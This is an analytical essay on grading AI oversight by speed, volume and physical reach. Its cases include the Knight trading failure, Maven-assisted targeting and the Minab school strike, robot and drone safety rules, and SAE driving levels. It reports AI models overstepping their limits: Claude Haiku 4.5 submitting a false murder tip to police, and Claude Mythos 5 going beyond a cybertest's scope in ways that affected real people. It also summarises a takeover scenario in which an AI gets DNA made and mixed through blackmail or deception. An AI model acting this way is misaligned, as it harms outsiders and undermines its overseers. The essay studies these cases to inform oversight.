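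Two messages a second is 7,200 an hour. The ten agents in the earlier example take 6,000 actions an hour, so they would fall below that threshold even if all their actions concerned one instrument. Yet a reviewer could see only 2% of what they did. The threshold is therefore a poor guide to when human review stops working. This matters less in finance than it might elsewhere, because the order limits and kill switch also apply to slower algorithmic trading.

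Averaging over a long period can also make a burst of activity look slow. Knight's 4 million trades, spread evenly over 154 stocks and a month of 21 trading days, come to about 0.05 trades a second in each stock. A rule meant to prevent such failures needs a limit that applies within seconds, as the venues' limits do. Some AI developers' safety policies also include a speed threshold, in their case for the pace of AI research.

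### Targeting in the Iran war

Knight's router traded without anyone approving its orders. In military targeting, by contrast, people formally make each decision but may have little time for it.

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on February 28, 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled platform built by the software company Palantir. That is about one target every 86 seconds on average. This rate doesn't measure the time spent reviewing each target, because many people work in parallel and planners study some sites long in advance.

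Klare (2026) describes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* how Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It can rank possible targets, identify the unit best placed to strike each one, and suggest weapons and routes. Commanders then choose by clicking on a screen. After a strike, the system can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Officers are supposed to review every target before anyone orders a strike, but Klare cites a researcher's concern that approval could become a formality.

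On the first day, US missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The site had once been part of a military base, and US target data still listed it as military years after builders had separated the school from the base. How much Maven contributed to the mistake is disputed.

Early accounts blamed people for the error. US officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who said that the site had probably come from a list the military had compiled over decades, and that human analysts had missed changes visible in satellite images. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since comparing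 images or searching the internet could have revealed the school.

A later account gives Maven a larger role. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials described over-reliance on Maven as one of three failures, along with bad intelligence and outdated imagery. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and the system returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Some users had expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions, though it is unclear why they expected this. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours, and the pace of the attack left less time for further confirmation.

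Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, according to O'Connor.

The two accounts are partly compatible. The outdated record came first, and it would have been just as wrong in a slower system. More time with the same record might not have exposed the error, since Albergotti's sources thought reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt it. Time to obtain a new image or consult another source might have helped. One analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The evidence supports the claim that speed made correction less likely, but it does not establish that a slower campaign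 would have spared the school.

Review capacity also fell as the pace rose. Torpey reports that the civilian harm team at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no member of the military's civilian harm teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched. One person working without a break could have spent 86 seconds on each of the first day's 1,000 targets, while ten people could have spent more than 14 minutes on each.

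After the strike, Palantir added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said these features had already caught some anomalies. Such checks can keep up with the software, but human reviewers may not be able to. The checks help only if the system can access information that contradicts the faulty record, such as the analyst's 2019 remarks.

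Checking decisions afterwards is also difficult. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results, whoever or whatever made the decision. But *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (Airwars, 2026) reports that a US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes. Without such records, nobody can compare the error rates of strikes with and without AI. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven's targeting had reduced harm or improved accuracy. The rise in deaths does not prove that Maven caused the increase, however, since a change in the number or type of strikes could have the same effect.

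### Volume as a multiplier

One could accept all this and still argue that speed and volume don't need their own score. An assessor could multiply the expected harm from one action by the number of actions, then treat the total like any other risk of the same size.

But a higher volume of actions also lowers the chance of stopping an error, and does so unevenly. Suppose 1% of actions are wrong and the reviewer from the earlier example, who can check 120 actions an hour, catches 90% of the errors they look at.

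| Actions an hour | Share reviewed | Errors an hour | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 100% | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| 600 | 20% | 6 | 4.9 |
| 6,000 | 2% | 60 | 59 |

Going from 120 actions to 600 multiplies the volume by five but the uncaught errors by 41, as the system begins to take more actions than its reviewer can check. From 600 to 6,000, the volume rises tenfold and the uncaught errors twelvefold, so errors then grow almost in proportion to volume.

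A defender of the multiplier view could correctly reply that a careful estimate of the chance of stopping an error would already include this effect, so speed would add nothing further to a risk estimate based on it. But making that estimate requires measuring how many actions the system takes and how quickly their harm becomes irreversible.

The size of a risk also doesn't determine which oversight can work. Suppose one system takes a single action a day, with a 1% chance of losing $100,000. Another takes 100,000 actions a day, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $100. Both have an expected loss of $1,000 a day. A person could spend an hour examining the first system's daily action. Spending 30 seconds on each of the second system's actions would take 833 hours a day, so that system needs spending caps, automatic checks and sampled audits. If its errors share a cause, the cap also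 has to be low enough for the firm to survive a day when every action fails.

High volume alone does not justify heavy oversight. A spam filter may sort 100,000 messages a day, but its users can usually recover a misfiled message. High volume can also make faults easier to study. At 100,000 actions a day, an error that occurs once in 10,000 actions will happen about ten times a day, so an auditor can soon estimate how common it is. In a system that acts once a day, the same error would occur about once in 27 years, so people would have to look for it through testing and analysis.

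## Physical reach: what the system can change in the material world

A firm can refund a wrong payment, a user can recover a misfiled message, and software engineers can often undo a bad change by rolling back to a version they saved earlier. Physical damage, such as a broken hip, has no saved version to restore. People can sometimes repair it, at a cost, but some injuries are permanent.

Physical action also exposes people who never agreed to the risk. The user of a writing assistant chose it and can usually stop, but a pedestrian who meets a delivery robot on the pavement cannot approve its plan, read its log or switch it off. Software can harm outsiders too, as Knight's errors harmed other investors. However, a bystander has only seconds to react to a machine, so their protection depends almost entirely on the safeguards other people built into it.

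### Energy and injury

How hard a machine hits someone depends on its mass and speed, not on how it chose its route. Its kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. A 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h carries about 145,000 joules, the energy it would gain by falling about ten metres. A 30 kg delivery robot at 6 km/h carries about 42 joules, equivalent to a fall of 14 centimetres.

The car therefore has about 3,500 times as much energy. Its greater mass accounts for a factor of 50 and its greater speed for a factor of 69. Because energy rises with the square of speed, slowing the car to 25 km/h would remove three-quarters of its energy.

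A pedestrian doesn't absorb all this energy, because the car keeps moving after the impact. If machine and person end up moving together, the energy available to cause damage is

½ × (m₁ × m₂) / (m₁ + m₂) × v²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and v is the machine's speed. For a 75 kg person, this comes to about 6.9 kJ with the car and 30 J with the robot, so the car is about 230 times worse by this measure. If a wall stops the person from moving, nearly all of the machine's energy can go into the impact.

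Speed also leaves less time to intervene. If a remote supervisor takes one second to react, the car travels 14 metres and the robot 1.7. In the formula for expected harm, greater speed therefore raises the average harm and lowers the chance of stopping an error.

Energy is only a partial measure of physical reach. A slow robot can trip someone at the top of a staircase, and its battery can catch fire. A blade can cut with very little energy, and a vial of a dangerous virus can cause harm with none.

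### Force limits for robots

Safety standards for industrial robots limit what a machine can do to a person, whatever controls it. The main one is ISO 10218, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. It gives designers several ways to let people work near a moving robot arm.

One is to keep the person and the robot apart. Sensors track the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops before they can touch. Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, the arm moves towards them at one metre per second, and it needs half a second to react and stop. The person covers 0.8 metres in that time and the arm at most 0.5, so the robot must start to react when they are at least 1.3 metres apart. Designers then add a margin for measurement error. This is the time condition from the previous section,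 expressed as a distance.

Another way is to permit contact but limit its force. The 2025 edition absorbed an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066 (2016), which set limits for different parts of the body. For sustained pressure, the limit is 140 newtons on the chest, roughly the weight of 14 kg, and 65 newtons on the face. The limit for a brief impact on the chest is twice as high, because the person can move away.

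The revised standard also has a category, Class I, for the least dangerous robots, whose safety controls face less demanding requirements. A robot arm qualifies if it weighs no more than 10 kg, exerts no more than 50 newtons and moves no faster than 25 centimetres per second. The class is the same whether a programmer scripted all the arm's movements or an AI model chooses them.

The standard refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots because a low-force arm becomes dangerous when someone attaches a knife to it. How designers limit force also matters, since a powerful arm depends on its controls to stay within the limit, while an arm with weak motors cannot exceed it even if all its software fails.

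### Ground risk for drones

Drone regulators grade the danger to people below in a similar way. The *Specific Operations Risk Assessment* (SORA), from the international regulators' group JARUS, gives each planned flight a ground risk class based on the drone's size, its maximum speed and the number of people underneath. These are some of the starting values in version 2.5, published in 2024:

| People per km² | Up to 1 m wide and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m wide and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m wide and 75 m/s |
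|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Each tenfold increase in population density raises the class by one, so a small drone over a dense city can be in a higher class than a much larger one over farmland. Operators can lower the class with measures such as a parachute. If the class remains above 7, the flight falls outside the method and needs the stricter certification used for conventional aircraft. Otherwise, the class and the risk of collision with other aircraft determine how much evidence of safety the operator must provide.

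The drone's ground risk class does not depend on who or what steers it. Crew training and automatic flight protections come later, as safeguards the operator may have to demonstrate. The method therefore rates how much harm a crash could do before it covers how the operator will prevent one.

A US rule proposed by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in August 2025, Part 108, has some of the same features. It would permit routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) describes two ways to get approval, a permit for lower-risk flights and a certificate. Operators with a permit would face limits on drone weight, fleet size and the population density of the areas they fly over. Package delivery drones could weigh up to 55 pounds (25 kg) and agricultural drones up to 1,320 pounds (600 kg).

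A 25 kg drone falling from 120 metres could hit the ground with up to 29 kJ of energy, though air resistance would reduce this. The weight and population limits address that kind of harm, and the limit on fleet size addresses volume, so the permit treats reach and volume separately. The proposal would also ban flights over open-air gatherings and restrict hazardous cargo, according to PRIA's *FAA Considers Letting Drones Fly Beyond Their Operators’ Sight*.

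Pilots of crewed aircraft would bear part of the burden. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) explains that crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to these drones in some circumstances. Exceptions would cover aircraft using airports and heliports, aircraft in certain busy airspace, and flights over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comments on these provisions in January 2026. It has until December 7 to issue the final rule, which was still under White House review on December 3.

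### Supervision of mobile machines

The European Union's *Machinery Regulation* (2023) requires supervision of machines that both move and work without an operator in constant control, such as robot tractors and driverless warehouse vehicles. It applies from January 20, 2027. Road vehicles come under separate rules, some of which cap the speed of automated driving.

The regulation requires autonomous mobile machines to have, where relevant, a "supervisory function" that lets a person monitor them remotely. The supervisor need not watch continuously, but must receive a complete and accurate picture of how the machine is working, and warnings of dangerous situations that need a response. The supervisor can stop or start the machine, or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is not active.

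As well as having a supervisor, the machine must either work inside a protected enclosure or be able to detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. This matters because a remote supervisor could easily react too slowly. Bainbridge found that people cannot keep watching a quiet display. Warnings address this problem, but they help only if they come early enough.

The supervision duty depends on both reach and autonomy. The remote-controlled crane has no autonomous mode to supervise, and the sealed research agent has nothing physical to stop. However, the regulation's notion of autonomy is broad and could cover a warehouse vehicle that follows a fixed route, which would not count as autonomous under the ISO/IEC vocabulary.

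### AI models that direct laboratories

A laboratory robot may move only a few drops of liquid, so its danger depends mainly on what is in the drops and little on the robot's mass or speed.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Cell-free synthesis makes proteins from the extracted contents of cells, without growing living cells for each batch. GPT-5 chose the mixtures to test, robots prepared and measured them, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40% compared with the previous best result.

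People prepared and loaded the ingredients and helped improve the laboratory procedures. Before any work began, software checked that the robots could carry out each design. Checking every mixture by hand, at 30 seconds each, would have taken 300 hours. The software check alone would not stop a dangerous experiment, because a feasible design can still be unsafe. Much of the safety probably came from the task, which was to make a harmless fluorescent protein from a limited set of ingredients. The experiment covered only that protein and one production system, so it is weak evidence about how the same controls would work in a laboratory that handles toxins or pathogens.

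In an earlier experiment, which OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio reported in December 2025, GPT-5 proposed changes to a method for copying DNA. Human scientists carried them out and entered the results, and the best combination made the method 79 times as efficient. GPT-5 chose the changes to test in both projects, so its autonomy was broadly similar. But at Red Queen Bio a scientist handled every step and could have refused to carry out one that looked dangerous. When robots do the work, that check has to come from the people who stock the laboratory or from the software that accepts the designs.

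### Reach through people and institutions

A system that controls no machinery can still have physical effects if people act on its output. For instance, an AI model could order goods, hire someone, or report a crime.

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (Hutchinson, 2026, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*). Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. In the tip, the model claimed to recall a person "matching the description" in the area at the time and invited the police to get in touch.

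The tip was marked as spam and never reached homicide investigators. Police officials did not explain why. If it had reached them, detectives might have wasted time on it or questioned an innocent person.

Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. As Hutchinson notes, these instructions did not rule out submitting forms. A false murder tip is arguably destructive, but the model would have had to recognise that itself. On a computer, submitting the tip form is much the same action as booking a restaurant table. A single entry on a list of permitted actions can therefore cover actions with very different reach, because the effect depends on who receives the form and what they do with it.

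Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would call this a mediated environment, because the police would have had to act on the tip. But a detective reading the tip would not have known that an AI model wrote it. People who receive an AI system's output provide reliable oversight only if they know what to check and can refuse to act. In this case the spam marking, which Anthropic did not control, prevented the harm.

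After-the-fact auditing was slow. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7. A detective could have followed up on the tip long before then. The police called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the known cases as having "minimal real-world impact". That seems a fair description of those cases, but it does not measure the impact that was possible. Another model working through random web pages might send a similar message to a site with no effective spam filter.

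In response, Anthropic was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It also cut live web access for internal evaluations, Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Cutting access limits what an error can affect even if the training fails to prevent it.

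Like the police tip, a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute affected outsiders. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Although the target was simulated, the model had real internet access, which the institute had deliberately left on, as was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default.

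### Reach through control systems

Software can affect the physical world more directly through the computers that run power stations, pipelines and factories. In December 2015, human attackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity distributors and remotely opened circuit breakers. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to the US government's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016). The attackers used machinery that was already there, and staff limited the damage by going to substations and operating the equipment by hand, which restored the supply within hours.

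Attackers may not need to reach the controls to cause physical disruption. When criminals locked business computers at the US fuel company Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, the company shut down its pipeline as a precaution. Fuel stopped flowing for several days and some filling stations ran dry. An assessor who looked only at what the malicious software could operate would have missed this effect, because it came from the company's response.

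An assessment of an AI agent's physical reach has to cover what people and other systems do with its output, as well as its own tools. An agent whose only tool reads a power station's maintenance records still has some physical reach if engineers use its summaries to decide which valves to inspect. It has much more if software adjusts the valves automatically based on those summaries.

### Reach as a stand-in for severity

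One objection is that physical reach matters only because physical harm tends to be severe and hard to reverse. If so, assessors should measure severity and reversibility directly. A robot vacuum cleaner has physical reach but rarely does serious damage, while a program that deletes a hospital's only copy of its records could cause great harm with little direct physical reach, as Knight's router did.

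This objection is largely right about the final estimate of risk. Once an assessor knows how likely, severe and reversible each possible harm is, adding points because the harm is physical would count the same thing twice. A rule that treated every robot as more dangerous than every program would also be wrong.

But assessors rarely know the severity in advance, and predicting it may depend on predicting how the software will behave. They can measure mass, speed and force before anything goes wrong. A designer who knows that a robot weighs 30 kg and cannot exceed 6 km/h can calculate an upper limit on the energy of a collision on level ground without predicting what its software will decide. Such a limit is especially useful for an autonomous system, whose decisions are the hardest part to predict.

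Physical reach also affects the choice of oversight. Suppose a faulty payment and a robot collision would each cost $10,000. The firm could delay the payment for an hour so that someone can check it, but it cannot delay a collision, so the robot needs a lower speed, a barrier or a sensor that stops it. A score based only on severity would rate the two failures the same, even though they need different controls.

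Physical reach is worth recording separately, even if it does not add to the total risk, because it helps people judge how severe a harm could be and choose controls.

### Catastrophe without robots

A more serious objection is that an AI system could cause a catastrophe without controlling any machine. Yudkowsky made this argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). In one of his scenarios, a highly intelligent AI designs molecules and emails the DNA sequences to commercial labs that make DNA to order. It then uses payment, blackmail or deception to get someone to mix the vials that arrive by post. An oversight rule that measured physical reach only by the machines a system controls would give this AI the lowest score.

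A rule that counts only machines under the system's direct control would not cover this scenario, because the AI needs no robot and can act through laboratories and postal services. But the scenario still has a physical stage, in which someone has to make, deliver and mix the DNA using equipment that other people own.

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, RAND, 2025) examines how an AI might use nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate to wipe out humanity. The researchers concluded that this would be extremely difficult, though they could not rule it out. The AI would need to have the objective of causing extinction, gain control of key physical systems, persuade or deceive people, and keep running without humans to maintain it. The last requirement makes extinction much harder to cause than a disaster that kills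 millions, so their conclusion is less reassuring about smaller catastrophes.

A loose definition of indirect reach would give almost every system a high score, because almost any chatbot could in principle persuade someone to do something harmful. A useful grade would have to reflect how many people or systems must cooperate before harm occurs, and how likely each is to notice a problem.

Suppose a dangerous order has to pass three people, each of whom catches nine in ten such orders. If they judge independently, one order in 1,000 gets through. If all three rely on the same forged document, as many as one in ten could get through. Even with independent reviewers, an AI system that placed 1,000 separate dangerous orders would have a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. High speed and many copies can therefore make indirect physical harm a serious risk, even when each order is very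 likely to be stopped.

People can also put controls at the physical stage. DNA suppliers can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and power companies can keep manual switches. These controls work against people as well as AI systems, and they don't require anyone to understand the model's plans. But they block only the routes someone has thought of, and a supplier that does no screening leaves a gap the others cannot close.

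## Driving automation levels

Cars are a demanding test for any single scale of oversight because they are heavy and fast, they move among people who never agreed to the risk, and thousands of them can run the same software. Yet for more than a decade engineers and regulators have described them with one series of numbers, from 0 to 5, taken from SAE International's J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

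SAE first issued J3016 in January 2014 and last revised it in April 2021. The ISO equivalent, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is still current, but ISO has marked it for revision. The German standards body DIN lists a project, begun in August 2023, to replace the ISO text under the same title.

### Who drives, who watches and who takes over

SAE's levels depend on how a person and a system divide the "dynamic driving task", which means steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what happens there. The task does not include choosing a destination.

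| Level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road | Takes over on failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1 | Person and system | Person | Person | Limited |
| 2 | System | Person | Person | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Level 1, the car might keep its distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver steers. At Level 2, the car also steers, but the driver has to notice its mistakes and correct them immediately. A Level 3 system drives and monitors the road by itself, for instance in a motorway traffic jam. The person can look away but must be able to take over when alerted. At Level 4, nobody needs to be ready to take over, because the car brings itself to a safe stop if something fails or it is about to leave the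 conditions it can handle. Driverless taxis work this way. A Level 5 car would do the same anywhere a typical driver could go.

The levels describe the role a person is supposed to play, so SAE still calls a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep the "fallback-ready user". SAE expects a Level 3 system to keep driving for at least several seconds after alerting the user to take over, and a car at 100 km/h covers about 140 metres in five seconds. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, estimates in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that Level 2 supervisors who have mentally tuned out can easily need tens of seconds to understand the situation again. A Level 3 user has even less reason to follow the traffic.

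Some automation does not raise a car's SAE level. Automatic emergency braking can stop a fast-moving car without anyone's approval, but SAE classifies it as Level 0 because it acts only briefly and does not change the driver's role.

### The operational design domain

The operational design domain is the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h). All the conditions have to hold at once, so it should not drive there at night.

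SAE calls the division of roles between person and system "orthogonal" to these conditions, meaning that either can change without the other. For example, a cruise control system could be designed for high speeds, low speeds or both without changing the driver's role. But SAE acknowledges that J3016 combines the two into a single set of levels for simplicity.

The person has nothing to do at either Level 4 or Level 5, and the two levels differ only in where the car can go. The last step on the scale therefore measures operating conditions, while the earlier steps measure the division of work. To address this, SAE describes a system by both its level and its operational design domain, a combination it calls a "usage specification".

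A usage specification covers much of what an assessor would want to know about autonomy and physical reach. The level shows which driving decisions the system makes, and the operating conditions show how fast it may go and which road users it may encounter. The vehicle's mass and the size of the fleet would need separate entries. SAE assigns a level to the feature in use in one vehicle, so the level is the same whether a company runs one taxi or 4,000.

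SAE objects to the word "autonomous" because it can hide a car's dependence on outside help, and because even the most advanced systems follow algorithms and their users' commands.

### Labels from the manufacturer

SAE describes the levels as nominal, meaning the numbers serve as names, and says that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3. It also rules out fractional levels such as 2.5. The levels are ordered in that the system takes over more of the driving from Level 0 to Level 4, but they don't rank danger, technical sophistication or the amount of supervision a car needs. Adding a fixed amount of oversight at each level wrongly assumes that they do.

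According to SAE, no complete set of tests could conclusively establish a system's level, so the manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the system to do. Koopman points out that a car that crosses the United States without any help from its driver is still Level 2 if its maker intends a person to supervise it. SAE holds that a prototype designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 during road tests, even with a test driver ready to intervene.

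A driving automation level is a weak basis for a legal duty because the manufacturer chooses it and outsiders cannot conclusively prove the choice wrong. Speed, mass and the number of cars on the road are easier to check.

### An enclosed shuttle and a motorway car

SAE notes that Level 4 vehicles have run for decades as airport shuttles and people movers, on fixed courses with barriers that keep everyone else out. SAE contrasts them with a Level 3 car on open roads, which needs much more capable technology despite its lower level. The level is also a poor guide to danger, as a comparison with a Level 2 car shows.

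Suppose a loaded shuttle weighs 3,000 kg and travels at 20 km/h, while a Level 2 car weighs 2,000 kg and travels at 120 km/h on a motorway. By the energy formula in the section on physical reach, the shuttle has about 46 kJ of kinetic energy and the car about 1,100 kJ, or 24 times as much. The shuttle can usually stop if its software fails, but if the car's software steers towards another lane, a possibly inattentive supervisor has to notice and correct it while the car travels 33 metres a second.

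The comparison depends on more than energy. A 15-tonne airport train at 50 km/h would carry about 1,450 kJ, more than the car, but its barriers keep people out of the way. Those barriers are a form of oversight, so the train is safe because people have already controlled it heavily. A regulator therefore cannot judge from the automation level alone how much oversight remains to be added.

The Level 2 car also has weaker built-in limits. SAE's definitions require Level 3 and 4 systems, but not Level 1 and 2 systems, to enforce their own operating conditions. A driver can therefore use some Level 2 systems on roads they were not designed for, which Koopman reports has contributed to many severe crashes. A driver may not know how faded a lane marking can be before the camera stops detecting it. Koopman argues that the car should enforce such limits automatically, and that cameras should check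 whether the driver is paying attention.

Improving a Level 2 system can make its rare failures more dangerous. Koopman imagines one that stops correctly at 999 stop signs in a row and then drives through the next. A driver who passes ten stop signs a day would see that failure about once every 100 days, and would probably have stopped watching for it. A fleet of 100,000 such cars would fail this way about 1,000 times a day. The cars would stay at Level 2, so their level would not reflect the driver's growing trust or the size of the fleet.

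### The Level 2 loophole

Many US states regulate automated vehicles only at Levels 3 to 5. Koopman argues that this gives companies an incentive to declare their systems Level 2, which keeps them outside those laws and puts the blame for a crash on the human supervisor. A Level 4 prototype with a safety driver and a Level 2 car with an attentive owner can look the same from outside, because both have a person who watches and is supposed to step in.

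Koopman has made this criticism for years, with an early version in Streetsblog USA's *Op-Ed* (2021). *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021) accuses the industry of promoting J3016 as a basis for safety regulation, although J3016 is explicitly not a safety standard. The loophole could grow if the supervisor is outside the car. Koopman describes a hypothetical company that has one remote person watch ten cars and still claims Level 2 because a human is supervising.

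Uber made a similar argument in December 2016, when it put self-driving cars on the road in San Francisco without a test permit because a person was monitoring each one. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revoked the registrations of 16 cars about a week later. A regulator can therefore reject a company's description of its car, but it has to be willing to argue about what the car really is.

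The standard's defenders reply that it was never meant to do the job critics expect of it. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global, accepts that J3016 is not a comprehensive tool for regulators, but says it is "not meant to be regulation", only a common vocabulary for something that previously had none. SAE itself warns against concluding that a system is unsafe because it does not meet the definition of a given level.

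This is a good defence of J3016 but not of laws that rely on it. It is also incomplete, because SAE says one purpose of the levels is to help settle the scope of laws and regulations, and the loophole is a problem of scope. However, a company that relabels a Level 4 prototype as Level 2 because it has a test driver is misusing J3016 by SAE's own account, though the company's intent is difficult to prove.

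Koopman's proposals rely on observable features. *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024) would create a category for Level 2 systems that can also turn at junctions, and regulate them together with Level 3. Koopman has since proposed treating any car with a remote connection that can control its movement as an autonomous vehicle, whatever its maker calls it. An inspector can check for a remote connection or watch a car turn at a junction, but manufacturers could design systems to fall just outside a new category.

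### Speed caps and safety cases

In 2020, UNECE, the United Nations body that coordinates vehicle rules, adopted Regulation 157, the first international rule for a Level 3 system. It covered cars that keep themselves in lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, and it capped their speed at 60 km/h. A 2022 amendment raised the cap to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes.

The level remained at 3, so it does not reflect the increase in the speed limit from 60 to 130 km/h. A car at the new limit carries 4.7 times as much kinetic energy. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 130 metres to stop instead of 28, so its sensors have to detect obstacles much farther away. The regulation normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car begins its own emergency stop. In ten seconds, the car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and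 361 metres at 130 km/h.

Level 2 cars are also regulated in Europe, under UNECE Regulation No. 171. Koopman notes that its requirements still differ considerably from those for higher levels.

In June 2026 UNECE adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). They include a global technical regulation, which each country has to put into effect through its own rule-making, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explained before the vote.

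The new rules rely on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system poses no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers also need a safety management system (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). They must submit to audits, carry out credible tests, monitor and report on their cars in service, and fit driving data recorders (Xinhua, *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role*, 2026). Siddartha Khastgir, an expert on automated driving, calls the approach "use-case agnostic", meaning that it doesn't depend on what the vehicle is for (University of Warwick, *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN*, 2026).

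A safety case can account for speed, surroundings and fleet size together without a fixed formula. A taxi company could argue that its cars are safe at 50 km/h in one city, but that it needs more evidence before they use motorways. But the manufacturer writes the case, so the protection depends on how well the authorities can challenge it. Monitoring the cars in service helps because it tests the argument against what they actually do.

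### US crash reports

The United States gathers some of that evidence through crash reports, and requires companies to report more kinds of crash at higher automation levels. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes if the driving system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, a company must report a Level 2 crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, the car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or an airbag inflates. For Levels 3 to 5, it must also report crashes that leave a vehicle needing a tow, and minor ones likely to cause more than $1,000 of property damage.

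A driverless taxi with an expensive dent therefore appears in the data, while a Level 2 car that leaves the road and needs towing may not. A practical reason for the difference is that a taxi company inspects its own fleet, whereas ordinary drivers own very large numbers of Level 2 cars, and the makers may not learn of a minor crash.

Regulators therefore know least about the systems that depend most on a person's attention. The reports also omit the distance driven with each system switched on. A Level 2 system with 100 reported crashes could be safer than one with 50 if it has covered three times the distance. Total mileage for each system would let regulators compare crash rates without requiring a report on every minor crash.

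### Crash rates of driverless taxis

Researchers can calculate crash rates per mile for driverless taxis. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) did this for the US company Waymo's cars up to the end of January 2025 in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They took the crashes from reports to NHTSA and the mileage from Waymo, then compared the rates with those of human drivers in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle.

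Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than human drivers that caused an injury, inflated an airbag or led to a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where crashes causing an injury were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 types of crash.

Driverless cars also had fewer insurance claims, a measure that takes some account of who was at fault. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024) counted nine property damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. At the claim rates of human drivers in the same areas, the expected numbers were 78 and 26.

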